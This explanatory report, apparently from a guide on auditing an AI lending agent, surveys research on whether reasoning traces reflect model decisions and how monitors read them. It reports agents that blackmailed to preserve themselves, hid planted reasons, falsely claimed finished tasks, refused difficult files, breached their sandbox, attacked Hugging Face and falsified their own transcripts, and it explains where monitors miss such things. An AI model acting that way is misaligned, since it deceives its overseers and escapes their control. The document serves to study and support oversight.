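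The highest scores in Basu and Chakraborty's study also look doubtful. On the film reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have matched the original answer about half the time. A rate of 1.6% would mean that the model almost always chose the opposite answer when given the review and one of its own steps. More likely, many replies were empty or unreadable and the software counted them as changes. A similar error had occurred with Claude on news topics, where necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty fixed the software that read its answers. Their conclusion that reinforcement learning makes models use their steps depends heavily on scores like o4-mini's, so it needs an independent check.

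### The last word in the trace

Many traces used in research end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how much this line matters by giving Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, 300 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Errors in the last third of the solution cut accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the final answer line, errors in the same part cut accuracy by 4 points. The late steps had seemed important mostly because the model was copying the answer.

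Garcia also gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Models with about 7 billion weights got almost none of these problems right. Larger models were much less affected, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time.

Byrne's trace ends with "Decline." If an auditor changed her income to €3,400 but left that word in place, a small model might refuse her just by repeating it. Garcia recommends checking where the answer appears in a trace, testing errors at every position, and asking the question with no trace. The last control would also show how many of the medical questions Claude could answer without steps.

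Garcia checked models while they were writing their traces and found that they had settled on the answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. A model can therefore work through the steps as it writes them, even if it copies the answer from the last line when given a finished trace.

### Letting the model write the alternative

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) stop a trace at a chosen sentence instead of handing back a finished trace. They let the model continue from there many times, and compare the outcomes with and without that sentence. Suppose Larkfield's agent approves Byrne in 60 of 100 continuations that start just before "Only one slip though", and in 25 of 100 that start just after it. The sentence then lowers her chance of approval by 35 percentage points.

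A deleted idea may return later in different words, so Macar and colleagues also remove it each time it reappears. They used this method on a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail a company executive. Four models had written sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences usually disappeared for good after one to four removals. Their absence made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail, although a reader would naturally have taken them as the motive. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect.

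The experiment also compared sentences the researchers wrote with ones the models produced. Handwritten doubts and ethical objections changed the rate of blackmail only slightly, while similar sentences from the models sometimes reduced it to zero. The models often ignored text that didn't fit what they had been writing. A test that uses only handwritten edits can therefore make a trace look less important than it is.

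In a case closer to Byrne's, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. They changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning. But remarks that the candidate was overqualified strongly favoured rejection, and the names affected which remarks the model made. Larkfield's auditor could similarly check whether the agent calls a second job "casual" more often at some addresses than at others. The auditor would need raw traces from many files, and could continue a trace from the middle only if the model allows it.

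### Planting a reason

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes a method called Thought Injection, which adds a reason to the trace instead of removing one. The researchers gave three open-weight models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". For each request, one item almost always appeared in the answer, in this case Einstein. The researchers then began the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave Einstein out, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself.

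Some of the planted reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans. Others were plausible, for example that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name. The models produced 45,000 lists, 30,000 of them with a planted reason. The researchers then asked why the item was missing.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason |
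|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, all three models included the item in more than 99% of their lists. Text in a trace can therefore greatly change an answer. But "I must avoid Einstein" is an instruction as well as a reason, and the test doesn't show that models follow their own reasoning as closely.

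The rates of admission may be too low. There were as many follow-up questions as lists with a planted reason, so the models seem to have been asked to explain an omission even when their list included the item. If so, DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% admission rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63% when counting only lists that omitted the item. Excluding the other lists barely changes the results for extreme reasons. The models rarely admitted these and often gave an innocent explanation instead, such as wanting to cover different fields of science.

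### Probes and patches

Other methods examine the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every piece of text. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from one of these lists, using many examples where the right prediction is already known.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used probes to test when models compute their answers to problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each layer and each position in the text on 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its steps, the best probe predicted A only 18% of the time and B about half the time. While the model was writing, accuracy rose to at least 97% for both. Eight other models gave similar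 results.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. When Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B puzzles about matching brackets, a probe could read with 82% accuracy how deeply the brackets were nested, but the model got none of the puzzles right.

Kudo and colleagues therefore added a second test, activation patching. They ran a model on one problem and saved its internal numbers, then copied some of them into a run on a different problem. If the model then gave the first problem's answer, the copied numbers must have affected the answer. Copying the internal numbers from the written steps often had this effect, while copying those from the problem statement had little effect, so the final answer depended on the written steps.

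Any patch can disrupt a model, so *Bypassing the Rationale* compares the damage from patching reasoning text with that from similar patches elsewhere. Barez and colleagues recommend causal checks such as patching before treating a chain of thought as an explanation.

Other studies found less dependence on the written steps. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) report in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* that answers often didn't depend on the reasoning, even when it was long and detailed. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that most steps had very little effect on the answer, while some had a strong effect. The tasks may partly explain the difference. Kudo and colleagues chose arithmetic that the models couldn't easily do without writing it down, and they acknowledge that simpler tasks might give different results.

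Their title also overstates what they tested. They asked whether the answer came from the steps, and explicitly left aside why the model wrote those steps. Larkfield's agent could lean towards a refusal because of Byrne's address, write "Leave it out" for that reason, calculate 43% from the lower income, and refuse her. The refusal would depend on every step after the biased choice, so the trace could pass both tests without showing that her address played a role.

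To detect an early decision, an auditor would have to look at the model before it starts writing. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a LessWrong post, describes changing the answer a model seems to hold at that point and counting how often its final answer changes. According to Kudo and colleagues, the post's probes could predict answers in advance on sports questions but did poorly on logic puzzles.

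A probe might predict loan refusals before the agent has written a word simply because applicants with high debts are usually refused. An auditor should compare the probe with a program that sees only the figures in the file. If the probe predicts no better than that program, its predictions don't show that the agent decided early.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph can reveal steps that nobody expected, whereas a researcher using a probe has to choose in advance what to look for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the method. Researchers train a replacement for parts of the model, built from units called features that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. Software then traces how the features influence one another on a single prompt and draws a diagram leading from the words of the prompt to one word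 of the output.

The researchers check a graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Texas as an intermediate step. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

Some of Claude's explanations also didn't match its calculations. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another, but when asked, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. In another case, a user suggested an answer to a problem that Claude couldn't calculate. The graph showed Claude working backwards from that answer to choose an intermediate figure that would lead to it. An auditor would want to detect this kind of reasoning in a loan decision.

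The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement also misses part of the computation, and the graph doesn't show how the model selected the earlier words it used. Byrne's file has several documents and her trace has dozens of words, and each word would need its own graph.

### Turning internal activity into text

The simplest text readout, called the logit lens, converts the numbers from an early layer into the next word they make most likely. Basu and Chakraborty applied it to a model with 1.5 billion weights on 15 mathematics problems. The predicted word stopped changing at layer 7 of 28. They interpret this as an early commitment to the answer, but 15 problems and one small model are weak evidence for that.

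More recent methods give their results in sentences. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, which they called Activation Oracles, to take in another model's internal numbers and answer questions about them in plain English. An auditor could give an oracle the numbers from the moment the agent wrote "Leave it out" and ask what the agent was treating as important. The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned particular facts or bad tendencies in training, and the oracles recovered some of this information even though it wasn't in the prompt.

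An oracle is a language model, so it can produce a convincing answer that has no basis in the numbers. Testing it on known secrets shows how often it is right about those secrets, but not whether it is right about Byrne. A stricter check would have another program reconstruct the original numbers from the oracle's description alone. If the description left out something important, the reconstruction should be poor.

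| Method | Takes in | Returns | Main check | Access through a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Internal numbers and labelled examples | A prediction, such as "decline" | Accuracy on new examples, then patching | Research services for open-weight models |
| Attribution graph | The model, a trained replacement and one prompt | A diagram of influences on one word | Changing features in the original model | Neuronpedia, for some small open-weight models |
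| Text readout | Internal numbers, sometimes with a question | A word or a description | Models with known secrets | Mainly published code for open-weight models |

The US National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers run probes and patches remotely on open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a public website, generates attribution graphs and has an API. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't return the internal activity of their hosted models to ordinary customers. Larkfield therefore can't add any of these methods to its audit interface unless it switches to an open-weight model or its supplier cooperates. The supplier could run a probe itself and return the result with each decision, but Larkfield would have to trust the supplier's account of what the probe measured.

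### When the test changes what it measures

All tests that edit a trace or patch a model assume that the model otherwise works as usual. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that this can be false. They gave GPT-OSS-20B 256 additions of three-digit numbers, with traces in a standard format, and changed a digit in one of the steps. If the model was using that step, its next result should have changed to match, which happened in 39.3% of cases on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

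A model that keeps its answer after someone inserts an error into its reasoning may have corrected the error rather than ignored the reasoning. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after the error, it openly corrected it in 73.3% of the 60 traces they labelled by hand. The model might have relied on the step if nobody had tampered with it.

To test this, they controlled the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much it draws on each earlier piece of text. They recorded attention patterns from problems without errors and forced the model to use them while it read one altered step. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1% when it could adjust its attention freely. With patterns recorded from other altered problems, the figure was 14.7%, so the increase didn't come just from holding its attention fixed. When the model detected the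 error, it apparently shifted its attention away from the altered step.

Fixing a model's attention is also an intervention, and it may disable a check that the model normally makes. The result concerns one step of simple addition in one model, but it offers another explanation for low scores on edit tests. A capable model may keep its answer because it detects the edit, which could also explain some of the decline in faithfulness that Lanham and colleagues found in larger models.

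Changing a model's internal activity can also cause the opposite mistake, making a part appear to matter when it has no role in ordinary runs. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a change switched on a pathway that the model didn't normally use.

Changing Byrne's file instead of the agent's trace avoids some of this trouble. An application with a different address looks like any other, so it gives the agent no error in its own reasoning to detect. But comparing the decisions on the two files wouldn't show which sentence in the trace was responsible for any change in the decision.

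## How auditors read large numbers of traces

Larkfield refused 3,472 loan applications in the first quarter. Rerunning each one 100 times with a different address would take almost 350,000 runs and would test only for an influence someone already suspected. To find problems nobody has suspected, an auditor has to read the agent's traces or have software read them. Traces leave things out, but one incriminating passage is enough to start an investigation.

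### Why an incomplete trace can expose misconduct

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour. Its many authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

One reason is that hard tasks force some reasoning into text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed series of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can't go back to an early one unless the model writes it down and reads it again, so a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text at some point. Larkfield's agent could probably add up two pay slips without writing anything. But to hide a pattern of refusals from an auditor, it would have to plan and keep track of what it had concealed, and it would probably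 need to write some of that down.

The other reason is that models often write down thoughts they could have kept internal, such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. This habit is less dependable, because training could remove it without making the model behave any better.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write only harmless-looking reasoning and do the rest internally, and that some serious harms may need little reasoning. Bias against an address needs almost none, so finding nothing suspicious in Larkfield's traces isn't strong evidence that the agent is safe.

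They also warn that readable reasoning may not last. One danger is training models to write acceptable thoughts. Another is that heavier training on outcomes alone could let the reasoning drift away from ordinary English. They ask developers to test for such losses, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of a trace can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. It depends on the reader as well as the model. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI point out in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a perfectly faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. To measure monitorability, they needed cases where they already knew what the monitor should find, so they built three kinds of test.

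In an intervention test, researchers change a model's input and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In one such test, a model judges who is in the wrong in a personal anecdote, and is sometimes told that the user wrote it. The monitor is always told that the model had this information, even when it didn't, so that only the model's output differs between the cases with and without it.

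Process tests use mathematics and physics problems that have hard-to-guess answers and few known solutions, which experts listed in advance. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly used one of those solutions, and the monitor has to find it in the trace.

Outcome-property tests rely on results that reveal the behaviour. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes all the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of a decision to cheat.

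The main score multiplies two rates:

```
score = share of real cases flagged × share of clean cases passed
```

Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces contain misconduct. A monitor flags 90 of them but also flags 180 of the 900 clean traces, so it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flipping a coin would score 0.25. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 90% of the traces correctly but score zero, which is why accuracy is a poor measure. The score doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, so auditors can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, they can't tell from the score alone how many flags will be false alarms.

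Like hint tests, intervention tests need an adjustment for answers that would have been the same anyway. If an agent refuses 30% of test files with one address and 50% of the same files with another, the second address accounts for at least 20 of every 50 refusals, or 40%. Guan and colleagues give a monitor full marks for detection if it flags at least that share. This standard can be lenient. In one of their illustrations, a hint causes 16 in 17 of the matching answers but the guaranteed minimum is 12 in 17, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get full marks.

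### What the tests found

Guan and colleagues found that a monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answers, and that a monitor given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer could sometimes replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them also helped, although they call this result preliminary.

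The monitors' failures fit the argument about hard tasks. In one set of tests, the models' tools didn't work, and some models claimed to have finished the task anyway. Monitors missed a number of these lies, probably because the models didn't need to plan them. In the other outcome-property tests, the misses that the researchers examined seemed to come from wrong labels.

The researchers also deliberately damaged two models. They rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its traces became very short, some consisting of a filler word such as "Weasel", and its score fell sharply. They penalised the other for mentioning three topics, and its score fell on only one of 13 tests. A developer that ran only a few tests could easily miss such narrow damage.

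Ordinary reinforcement learning seemed to do less harm. In two large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, though it dipped clearly midway through the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. Two runs are too few to show that further training is safe.

All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read traces from other OpenAI models more easily. The tests left out the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3 models because their developers return only summaries of the models' reasoning. Larkfield's supplier also returns only summaries, so these scores don't show how well a monitor would work on the text Larkfield holds.

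### Models that reason without writing

The argument about hard tasks depends on the transformer's design. Some researchers have built models that feed lists of numbers, instead of words, back into themselves. Such a model could carry out a long plan without writing any of it down.

*Opaque serial depth* is a proposed measure of how much computation a model's design allows between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are the pieces of text it writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines the measure as the length of the longest serial computation between them. Serial steps must happen one after another because each needs the previous result. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten serial steps if a machine can add many pairs at once, because each step halves the number of values left to add.

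Opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which drafts a block of text all at once and revises it over several passes. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is at most 608,016 if people can't read what passes between the revisions, and at most 23,571 if they can. The upper bound for the matching ordinary model is 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's bound is 28.6 times as high in the first case and 1.1 times as high in the second.

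The measure can't determine which figure is right, because somebody first has to study the drafts and decide whether they make sense. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) suggests that text diffusion models will probably reason less legibly than ordinary ones, and considers counting only small amounts of text as readable points. Whole blocks of draft text would then presumably not qualify. Opaque serial depth also describes the limit of what a model could do unseen, not what it does, so it would be more useful to a developer choosing a design than to an auditor investigating Byrne's refusal.

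One argument for preserving reasoning that people can scrutinise is legal. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, Larkfield would owe Byrne the same explanation if it rented a model that reasoned without text, but it would have less evidence to base that explanation on. A developer that sells such models for these decisions could therefore leave its customers unable to meet their legal duties.

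This argument applies more to Larkfield's choice of supplier than to the supplier itself. None of the European provisions that apply to Larkfield clearly requires a developer to make its model reason in words. Korbak and colleagues make the more modest request that developers publicly document any decision to release a model without monitorable reasoning.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of outsiders trying to work out from traces what had happened. Two METR employees investigated with a colleague from Redwood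 Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The investigators received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by OpenAI by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit, they took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

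The auditors ended up with six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The early selection could have misled them badly. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They could request data and question researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved.

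### AI systems as readers

Most of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens (about 750,000 words), a person reading without a break would need around 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI.

The investigators ran twelve searches over the whole set of transcripts, including for agents that deceived people or tried to warn them. For each stretch of transcript, a model listed relevant entries, explained their context and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote reports. The reports came to well over 1,000 pages, so the investigators could check only a small part by hand.

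Many agents acknowledged in their traces that they were doing something unauthorised. One recognised that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A monitor could have caught such remarks even if other parts of the reasoning were unfaithful.

The AI readers performed less well. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

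The AI readers were also credulous. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. One AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the account, if anything, made the episode sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. It in effect accepted their approval as an excuse, even though those agents were suspects too.

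About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators used to read the evidence. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they acknowledge that they might have missed a lie. An auditor of Larkfield's agent could reduce this risk by using models from two developers to read the files and looking closely at those where the models disagree.

METR thinks a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both claims seem right. The AI readers were good at finding passages worth a person reading, but much worse at interpreting them.

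### Falsified entries

The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, so the recorded command or result differed from what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. More skilful ones would have been harder to notice, and the search missed at least one real case, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

The agents mostly wanted to fool a scoring program that they believed would read their transcripts, though OpenAI wasn't using one. The agents showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, which helped expose them. At least 20% of them clearly expressed a wish to tamper with their transcripts. An earlier search with looser criteria had put the figure near 50%, so a percentage from an AI reader is hard to interpret without the instructions it followed.

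The episode shows why an agent shouldn't be able to influence its own record. Tamper-evident logs don't remove the risk that it will.

### How the investigators tested their evidence

To check how complete the final set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent responsible for six more. One message remained unexplained. The investigators concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps.

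The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Their estimates were within a few minutes of these. In a separate test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An auditor could use such estimates to reconstruct the general course of events, but shouldn't rely on a single estimate to prove that Byrne's pay slip arrived before her refusal.

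An AI reader reported that 97 of 100 agents had joined the attack partly to learn about the scoring program. The investigators said they had no time to inspect those classifications carefully, so that figure deserves less trust than the completeness estimate, although both came from the same kind of reader.

### The terms of the investigation

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so that version paraphrases or omits the rest. The investigators marked their paraphrases and noted where they were unsure what a passage meant. This is more honest than blending the paraphrases into the text, but readers still can't check them against the originals.

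OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The two sides agreed that the report could describe its scope and terms. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

METR took no payment and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It praised OpenAI's willingness to share broader datasets, although the company didn't always do so at once. On 3 August the investigators proposed a more complete set but offered to continue without it, and OpenAI chose to keep to the existing data because assembling more would take substantial extra time. METR stands by its main claims, but admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

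Gyges criticized METR's later arrangement with Anthropic because the company could end the access whenever it liked, and that criticism applies here too. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the evidence and owned the model that read it. The investigators partly made up for this by running their own check, which exposed the weakness of the first selection. But they couldn't have forced OpenAI to replace it, and a less cooperative company could have left them with 30% of the story.

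### Audit agents with better records

AI readers may do better when the record is easier to search. DiscoveryAgent, a system of AI agents for scientific data analysis, saves every request, result and version of its code in an organised tree. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave separate "audit agents" access to this record and tested whether they could find errors in the system's reports.

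The researchers took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them, for example by inflating a result or deleting a caveat. They did this five times, choosing the claims again each time. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had access to the record and 0.268 when it had only the report. F1 combines the share of the claims it flagged that had been altered with the share of all altered claims that it caught.

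It did worse on the records of two other research systems. In one, a coverage figure in the report had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught the change, because the main summary only pointed to another file. In the other, a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it had been removed from the report. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. A missing warning leaves no false number to check, so an auditor should ask specifically what a report has left out.

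Half the claims in this benchmark were false, far more than an auditor would normally expect. The benchmark also treated the record as true and measured whether a report matched it, so an audit agent that relied on a falsified entry could still get full marks.

In a second experiment, eight people each had an hour to find errors in a research paper that DiscoveryAgent's audit agents had written. The researchers had inserted 36 errors. Four participants had an audit agent, the research records, the paper and the code, and found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each. The other four had only the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 each, or one in total.

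The difference is large, but its cause is unclear. The first group had both the records and AI help, while the second group was not allowed to use any AI tools. Giving the second group an ordinary AI assistant would have been a fairer test of the records. With only four people in each group, one very good or very bad reviewer could also change the averages a lot. Even with help, the participants found less than a tenth of the inserted errors.

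The audit agents also made mistakes that people caught. One reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after a participant pointed to a figure in the paper. Another agent correctly found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers went back to the saved state from before that round, tightened the controls and reran the later work.

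### Checking an AI reader's finding

Suppose Larkfield had raw traces and an AI reader reported that the agent had wrongly left out a second job in 340 refusals. The auditor should require a file number and an exact quotation for each case. Ordinary software can then check whether each quotation appears in the stored trace, which would catch invented passages with almost no effort. A person still has to read some of the quotations in context, because the AI reader can misinterpret a genuine quotation.

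The next comparison is with something the agent didn't write, and the right record depends on the finding.

| What the AI reader reports | What the auditor should compare it with |
|---|---|
| The agent received both pay slips | The gateway's log of what it sent to the model |
| The agent checked the applicant's credit before refusing | The credit agency's list of requests |
| The agent wrongly left out a second income | The original pay slips and the lending guide in force that day |
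| A loan officer reviewed the refusal | The review software's log and the staff rota |
| No trace mentions an address | Decisions on copies of the files with different addresses |

The auditor also has to look at files the reader passed as clean. A large enough random sample of these would show roughly how many cases it missed. Planting files with known errors gives a second estimate, as long as the reader can't tell which files were planted. To check that no files are missing from the search, the auditor can start from an outside list, such as the refusal letters Larkfield posted, and look for the trace behind each one.

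Byrne's case would pass the quotation check because her trace contains the words "Leave it out, use 3,000." Her pay slip proves that the second income existed. A person at Larkfield should decide whether leaving that income out was wrong, which depends on passage 12 of the lending guide and on whether a permanent café job with varying hours counts as casual work.

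## What operational metrics show and how they mislead

The metrics call in Nora Byrne's case returned 3,472 declines for the first quarter, of which staff reviewed 310 and overrode 62. From these counts, Larkfield could report an override rate of 20% (62 of the 310 reviewed) or 1.8% (62 of all 3,472 declines). A regulator might investigate a lender that reported 20% and ignore one that reported 1.8%. Neither figure shows how often the agent was wrong, because the counts don't show how Larkfield picked the 310 files or how carefully staff read them.

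### Eight useful metrics

| Metric | Formula | What it needs from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong decisions found ÷ decisions checked | A random sample, with a checker's verdict on each file |
| Override rate | Decisions staff replaced ÷ decisions staff reviewed | Every review, including those that changed nothing |
| Time to correction | Median time from the report of an error to its correction | Times of the decision, the report and the correction |
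| Approval gap | Approval rate of one group − approval rate of another | Each applicant's group |
| Input drift | Distance between an input's old and new distributions | The values the agent actually used |
| Calibration gap | Share of borrowers who defaulted − average risk predicted for them | Scores, and repayments months or years later |
| No-decision rate | Applications the agent didn't decide ÷ applications received | An entry for every attempt, including failed ones |
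| Record completeness | Decisions with every required field ÷ decisions made | A count of decisions from outside the log |

An error here means a decision that breaks the lending policy. Byrne's decline counts as one, but approving a loan that met the policy and later went unpaid doesn't.

Some of these metrics can mislead when reported alone. A language model sometimes refuses a task or passes it to a person, and an agent that did this with every difficult file would make fewer errors without reading pay slips any better. Larkfield should therefore report the no-decision rate next to the error rate. It should also report the number of open cases next to time to correction, since six errors corrected in three days are less impressive if four others have waited two months. Even then, time to correction would leave out the six months that Byrne's error went unreported.

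Even with 99% of records complete, the 124 incomplete ones could contain far more than 1% of the errors if the software tends to crash on unusual files.

An audit interface can also return response times, costs and token counts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes monitoring whether a system provides a consistent service from monitoring whether it works as intended. Byrne's decline took 25 seconds and every tool call succeeded, so it was a success by every measure of service. A sudden fall in token counts might prompt an engineer to look for a fault, but it wouldn't show whether any decision was right.

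### Drift and late results

Inputs drift when the applications Larkfield receives change over time. One measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, compares the share of applicants below each income in two periods and takes the largest difference. If 30% of applicants earned under €2,500 last year and 41% do now, and the difference is smaller at every other income, the distance is 0.11.

Incomes might stay the same while the share of applicants with two jobs doubles, which would roughly double the number of people exposed to the fault in Byrne's case. Larkfield therefore has to track the number of pay slips as well as the amounts. Drift is a reason to repeat old tests, but it doesn't prove that decisions have become worse. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to detect drift and needed agreed thresholds for acting on it.

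Calibration applies to the scoring model. Suppose Larkfield lent to 400 people whose predicted risk was close to 17%. If the model is well calibrated, about 68 of them should default. If 92 do, the actual default rate is 23% and the model underestimates the risk of lending to such borrowers.

This check takes time, because Larkfield has to wait for people to repay or default. It also leaves out everyone Larkfield turned down, so it can't show whether Byrne would have repaid the loan she didn't get in March. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued in April 2026, recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. It covers traditional models like Larkfield's scoring model but excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would give an American bank no direct guidance on an agent like the one that misread the pay slips.

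### What 300 correct decisions prove

Suppose the outside auditor draws 300 of the quarter's decisions at random and finds no errors. If the agent were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any large sample without errors, dividing 3 by the sample size approximates the 95% upper limit on the error rate.

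One per cent of 12,400 decisions is 124 people. The sample is also much weaker evidence about applicants who, like Byrne, have two employers. If they make up 5% of applicants, the sample contains about 15 of them, and 15 correct decisions rule out only error rates above about 18%. To learn more about this group, the auditor should draw 300 files from it alone.

The calculation assumes that the checker spots every error. If the checker misses half of them, the limit rises to about 2%. Checkers can differ widely in what they find, as reviews of compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, show. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city agency that enforces the law had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of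 NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

AI checkers can also reject correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models checking compliance work. Some models confidently rejected correct answers when the work came with an elaborate account of the procedure behind it. With such a checker, Larkfield's measured error rate could rise just because its records had become more detailed.

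### Why most alarms are false

Larkfield could also have software flag suspicious decisions as they happen. Suppose the alarm catches 95% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, and one decision in a thousand is bad. Among 100,000 decisions:

```
bad decisions:     100   × 95%  =    95 correct alarms
good decisions: 99,900   ×  2%  = 1,998 false alarms

share of alarms that are correct = 95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%
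```

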